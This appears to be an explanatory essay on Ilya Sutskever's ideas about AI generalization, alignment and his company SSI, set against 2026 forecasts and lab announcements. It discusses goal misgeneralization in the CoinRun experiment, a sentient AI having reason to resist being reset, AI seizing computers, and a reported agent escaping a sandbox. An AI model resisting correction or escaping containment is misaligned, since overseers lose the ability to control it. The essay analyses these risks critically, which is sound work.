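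Patel pointed out that, according to a paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the value of a half-finished solution is hard to estimate. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He suspected that emotions help people make such estimates. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Still, Sutskever did not think value functions, which make these estimates in AI systems, were the missing piece, because anything one can do with them can also be done without them, only more slowly.

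Sutskever granted that evolution might explain why people quickly learn skills that rely on sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes and reflexes that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine. Math and programming hardly existed until recently, so evolution had no time to prepare people for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argued, they probably just have better machine learning.

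This is a good argument against a special inherited talent for programming, but a weaker one against the possibility that programming reuses older abilities, such as planning, spatial imagination and language. Those abilities would also count as a better way of learning, but engineers might have to reproduce many inherited parts rather than one principle. Sutskever said there was such a principle and that he had opinions on it, but he declined to name it because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which could be an obstacle. Outsiders can't judge an idea he has not described, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that his company might soon show its first product.

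His view of learning also changed what he meant by superintelligence. He thought the term AGI had misled people. It arose as a contrast to narrow AI, such as chess programs, and pre-training then led people to expect one system to be good at everything from the start. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and pick up what they need through continual learning. He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who doesn't know much yet and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Sutskever thought this could lead to very rapid economic growth.

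Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, also wanted this. He planned to tell the next NeurIPS conference that "we need agents that learn continually", according to NeurIPS (2025). But continual learning complicates safety. Developers usually test a model before release, and those tests are less informative if the model then learns a profession by trial and error and picks up habits it didn't have during testing.

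### Alignment as a generalization problem

Sutskever suggested that unreliable generalization also makes alignment difficult. He said that a system's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to pursue them, and asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" For example, a model that learns honesty from ordinary conversations might learn a slightly wrong concept that allows half-truths, or it might learn the right concept but stop acting on it once it has far more power than it had in training. In both cases, it would behave well in the situations its makers had tested but badly in others. If he is right, finding out why people generalize so well would make AI safer as well as more capable. The work on weak-to-strong generalization had relied on a similar hope, that a strong model would grasp the intended task from faulty labels.

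The main objection is that a system can generalize its skills well but its goals badly, which is called goal misgeneralization. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going for the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward, so nothing in training had shown the agent which one the researchers intended.

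One reason to expect this kind of failure is that an agent with a mistaken goal may succeed by its own standard and so never get the correction that an agent with a mistaken idea of how to jump gets when it falls into a pit. Better generalization of skills alone would make the agent with the mistaken goal more dangerous.

Sutskever could reply that a person would have worked out what the task was for and avoided the agent's mistake, and that a system that generalizes like a person would too. That may well be true, but knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and con artists, for example, understand their victims very well. Sutskever raised a related difficulty when he said it was "really mysterious" how evolution made people care about their social standing. Nearly everyone cares about it, even though no sense organ detects it and the brain has to piece it together from a great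 deal of information. He had considered a few explanations and found none satisfying. Without one, better generalization might teach an AI what human values are, but researchers might still not know how to make it care about them.

### His forecast and the results of 2026

Patel asked when there would be a system that can learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported that he clarified this on X three days after the interview appeared, saying that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

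The clarification makes the prediction harder to refute, because Sutskever expects better models and higher scores. The clearest evidence against it would be a system built with current methods that learns an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person does.

Current methods went a very long way in mathematics in 2026. Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

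Memorization can't explain these results the way people use it to explain competition scores, because no forum had a solution to memorize. The results show that models can generalize far beyond known proofs. They also count against a simple reading of the story of the two students, since extremely heavy training evidently doesn't rule out original work. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that models can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. The proofs also don't show that models learn from as little practice as people do.

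Scores on broader tests rose too. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, up from 162 for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was uneven, though. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The example of the returning bug is probably outdated too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called the newest Claude "almost" AGI and wrote that its unevenness is no longer about simple errors.

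Test scores can't settle the matter if developers train for the tests, as Sutskever suspected. Epoch AI therefore tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. Like Sutskever, they attributed part of the gap between tests and real work to training for the tests, and they compared some models to a high school student whose teachers teach to the SAT. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. Models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and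 miss the key findings.

This fits Sutskever's diagnosis better than the mathematics does, because two models with nearly the same test scores differed widely at real work. But his claim is about how fast models learn a job, and this measures how well they do it now. Testing his claim would require giving a person and a model the same new job and the same instruction, then comparing how quickly each improves.

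Other forecasters now consider much earlier dates plausible. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main short-term worry is that AI development is itself becoming automated (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon this automation would lead to AI better than any human expert (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

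| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years (about 2030 to 2045) |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027 |
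| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation around 2040, with about a 20 percent chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 |

Christiano's forecast doesn't strictly contradict Sutskever's, since it leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. They disagree more about how it might arrive. Sutskever thinks people have to discover a better way for AI to learn, while Christiano thinks AI may soon do much of the research itself.

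Patel has changed his mind about this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that this weakness holds models back at work. But he now argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at, because a laboratory can try a new training method and measure whether it works. He cites METR, an independent evaluator, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. If Patel is right, models could find the principle that Sutskever rightly says they lack, and superintelligence could come before 2030. The best evidence against this is Epoch's finding that models doing research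 still tend to reuse old ideas and stop at their first attempt.

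## 2024 to 2026: SSI's straight shot and an AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, planning to build superintelligence without releasing weaker systems first. Fortune reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. In their founding statement, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and called SSI the first "straight-shot" lab. They said they would treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". They also said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

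Sutskever told Bloomberg at SSI's launch that he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for keeping scams, harassment and illegal material off their services. Trust and safety failures are common, and a company can usually correct them afterwards. A nuclear reactor, which he had already used as a comparison in 2023, has to be safe from the start, and its builders have to convince a regulator of that before they turn it on. SSI has not said what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe to run, or who outside the company would examine that evidence.

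The promise to keep safety ahead is also hard to check, because safety and capabilities have no common scale. It presumably means that SSI won't build a system until it knows how to control that system. The company would then have to slow down whenever its safety research stalled, even if a rival was about to build superintelligence first. The founding statement doesn't address that situation, and having no customers wouldn't help with it.

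### From a straight shot to "maybe"

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market, where he said a "rat race" forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and he thought staying out left more money for research. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his rivals divide their computing power among many projects, and that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas.

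He gave two reasons why the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to see great value in having powerful AI out in the world. He compared imagining future AI to imagining being old and frail, which people can discuss but not really feel. In his view, reading an essay about what an AI can do is no substitute for watching one do it, and over the previous year he had begun to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance".

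Patel had another argument for early release. He said planes crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed the failures and fixed them. He couldn't think of any technology that engineers had made safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even after a straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first.

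This answers only part of the argument. Giving a superintelligence to a thousand people and later to a million limits the harm from each failure, but its makers would still discover those failures in the most powerful system they had ever built. Releasing weaker systems first would let them learn from less serious failures.

Patel's argument also has a limit, because deployment makes a system safer only when people can notice its failures and survive them. Neither is certain with the deceptive superintelligence that Sutskever warned about in 2023. That is still a good reason to do much of the safety work before release, though Sutskever didn't give it here.

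### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever thought that AI companies had all locked onto one big idea, AI that improves itself. He proposed something he considered better to build: an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". A sentient being is one that can feel. He saw a case that this would be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, and his reasoning has three steps:

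1. The AI will itself be sentient.
2. A mind models others with the same circuits that it uses to model itself, because that is the most efficient way to do it.
3. Empathy emerges from this, as it does when people feel for animals, so a sentient AI would tend to care about other sentient beings.

He asserted the first step without arguing for it, and it goes much further than his "slightly conscious" post of 2022. Even if he is right, the AI's feelings might be very different from ours. Someone who has burned a hand knows what a burn is like for another person, but an AI that can resume from a backup might not mind being switched off. If it assumed people were like itself, it might not understand why they fear death.

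For the second step he mentioned mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Scientists still dispute how much these cells contribute to empathy. The efficiency argument is plausible, but language models may develop in the opposite order from animals. They learn to predict what millions of people write before developers train them to act as one particular assistant, so they may model themselves with circuits they first developed to model people. This might help Sutskever's case, since the AI's idea of itself would start out fairly human.

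The third step is the weakest, because it is possible to model a feeling without caring about it. A poker player can use the memory of his own fear to work out when an opponent is frightened, and then bluff. Sutskever's example of human empathy for animals is not very reassuring either. He conceded that one might think this empathy "not big enough", and many people who love dogs eat pigs. An AI that cared about us only as much as we care about animals would be the kind he had warned about in his highway comparison.

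Patel objected to the goal itself, arguing that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them. If there were ten trillion sentient AIs and ten billion people, only about one sentient being in a thousand would be human. An AI that gave them all equal weight would then put the AIs' interests far above people's whenever the two conflicted. Since software is easy to copy, anyone could shift the balance further by running more copies.

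The proposal also makes human control harder. Sutskever once wanted people to always be able to reset an AGI. If the AI is sentient and cares about sentient life, it has a moral reason to resist a reset, which might harm a being it cares about.

Sutskever conceded to Patel, "It's possible it's not the best criterion", but he thought the idea had merit and belonged on a short list that companies could consult when the time came. Later in the interview he described the aim more loosely, as a first superintelligence that cares for sentient life, cares for people, is democratic, or some combination of these. He also admitted that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". He expected things to go well "at least for quite some time" if the first few very powerful systems cared about sentient life. The proposal is best taken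 as a suggestion for others to improve on, since neither the goal nor the argument that it would be easier to reach is convincing as it stands.

### Limiting what a superintelligence can do

"The whole problem is the power," Sutskever said, and several of his other ideas would limit it. The most direct was to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence. He expected several companies to build superintelligence at roughly the same time, and thought a system running on a continent-sized computer cluster could be extremely powerful. A cap would help even if alignment was imperfect, because a weaker system can do less damage with a flawed goal. He was not sure how to impose a cap, but mentioned some kind of agreement.

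Computing power is the easiest thing to cap because inspectors can count chips. But Sutskever is looking for a way to make AI learn much more from much less. If SSI finds one, such a cap could become less useful, because a system within the limit could be far more capable than the people who set it expected.

He also suggested that superintelligent systems could be narrow. One company's AI might be superb at litigation and another's at some complicated area of business, because competition rewards specialization. Patel objected that an AI that learns like a person could learn every job, so the first company to have one could put a copy in each one. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a "strong intuition" that things would turn out differently. He argued that a company that had spent a huge amount on mastering one field would be hard to catch up with, so its rivals would rather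 master something else. That explains why latecomers might specialize, but not why the leader would stop at one field, especially if its copies can pool what they learn.

Sutskever also suggested not building "an RL agent in the usual sense", meaning a system that pursues one reward without end. People pursue a reward, tire of it and turn to another. He noted that the US government was designed as a never-ending fight between three parts. An AI that lost interest once it had made good progress would be less likely to go to extremes, such as seizing every available computer to improve its result slightly. But it might also lose interest in looking after people. Its designers would have to make it tire of some goals and not others, which is much the same problem as giving it the right goals.

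This leaves open what happens in the long run, when Sutskever expects governments and political systems to keep changing. He said every person might have an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report. The person would reply "Great, keep it up" but would no longer take part. His answer was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", a far more advanced version of the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The person would then understand whatever the AI understood. He said twice that he didn't like this solution, which he had also mentioned in 2023.

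It would solve the problem only if people could use that understanding to make decisions, because knowing what an AI is doing doesn't give them control over it. It also requires an AI that is already safe, since a misaligned one with a direct connection to people's brains would be well placed to manipulate them.

### Rival laboratories and governments

Sutskever also predicted that as AI grew more powerful, fierce competitors would start to collaborate on safety, governments and the public would want to do something, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". He thought the companies were relaxed because AI's mistakes still made it feel weak. The events of the following year support him best on the last point.

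*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

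Warnings alone would have proved little, because companies were already issuing them. Two weeks before Sutskever's interview came out, Rediff (2025) reported on an OpenAI warning about superintelligence. Delays are better evidence because they cost money. Anthropic's delay fits Sutskever's explanation particularly well, since Amodei said it was not a response to a specific security incident. OpenAI's pause followed an accident, which might have alarmed the company however powerful its AI felt. But Sutskever predicted a big change at all AI companies, and this evidence covers only two.

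The evidence for collaboration is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever probably had this in mind when he mentioned their "first small step". In December 2026, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted a joint statement by eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The rivals cooperated on security in this case, but the statement has little to do with alignment.

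On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All frontier laboratories would share these limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal is close to the cap that Sutskever wanted, though nothing suggests that he influenced it.

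Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, had suggested it the week before. If a model reads a text of N words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

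Perplexity would be a poor measure of the superintelligence Sutskever has in mind. His "superintelligent 15-year-old" would know very little at first, so it might predict text badly and look like a weak model, even though it could learn any job very fast.

Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to the principle, because a limit that companies can raise only by proving their safeguards would be a real constraint. But the criticism does apply to the proposal as published, since without a number or an inspector nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

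Sutskever also predicted that companies would converge on an alignment strategy, with something like care for sentient life as the goal. So far OpenAI has chosen a different goal. Altman and Brockman want AI to "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control, which gives humans the special status that Patel found missing from Sutskever's proposal.

His forecast about governments is too vague to test properly. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before he spoke, so at least one government was already acting. In a 2023 post for OpenAI, he, Altman and Brockman called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, though they admitted they didn't yet know how to design it. Companies were still asking governments to act in 2026. Altman urged the UN Security Council in September to adopt shared standards, and Amodei set out what he thinks AI legislation should include.

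### Money, rumors and secrecy

In 2025, Meta tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta and Sutskever replaced him. Patel said people had asked why a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had gained a lot of cash by leaving, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

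On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the company access to enough new Vera Rubin computers to increase its computing power tenfold. The announcement gave no sum, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. This fits his earlier statement to Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove an idea but would need more to build the best system. Nvidia invested after gaining "rare access" to the research, so its decision is some evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also sells the computers, and Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying them.

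Rumors of a first model followed in August. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release one that month. On August 25, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, posted that he had just received access to the most important model of the year. He didn't name its maker, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted, and readers guessed it was SSI. Globes described a model that updates its own weights as it reads, which would be a form of continual learning, but it relied on unnamed experts, and Sutskever didn't comment.

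These people had a financial interest in the excitement, and SSI does not appear to have released a model by early December. A release would have been hard to reconcile with the straight shot unless the model was already a superintelligence. In Nvidia's July announcement, SSI still described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product. But Globes reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch, the kind of pressure the founders had said they would avoid.

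Outsiders have almost nothing to judge SSI's safety work by. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that SSI had released no notable models or research papers, and 机器之心 found only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs on SSI's website. Early on, the analyst Chirag Mehta doubted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* that the founders themselves were clear about their milestones, and he advised people to watch whom the founders hired and who funded them. The experts Globes consulted in August thought SSI had probably made progress on learning, but were not at all certain that it had built a safer model.

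A company has a reasonable case for keeping a powerful learning method secret, since a careless rival could copy it. The case for keeping safety methods secret is much weaker, because they do the most good if every laboratory uses them. Sutskever himself wanted companies to have a short list of ideas to draw on. At OpenAI, his superalignment team promised evidence that would convince outside experts and published its experiments even when the results were discouraging, but SSI has published nothing comparable.
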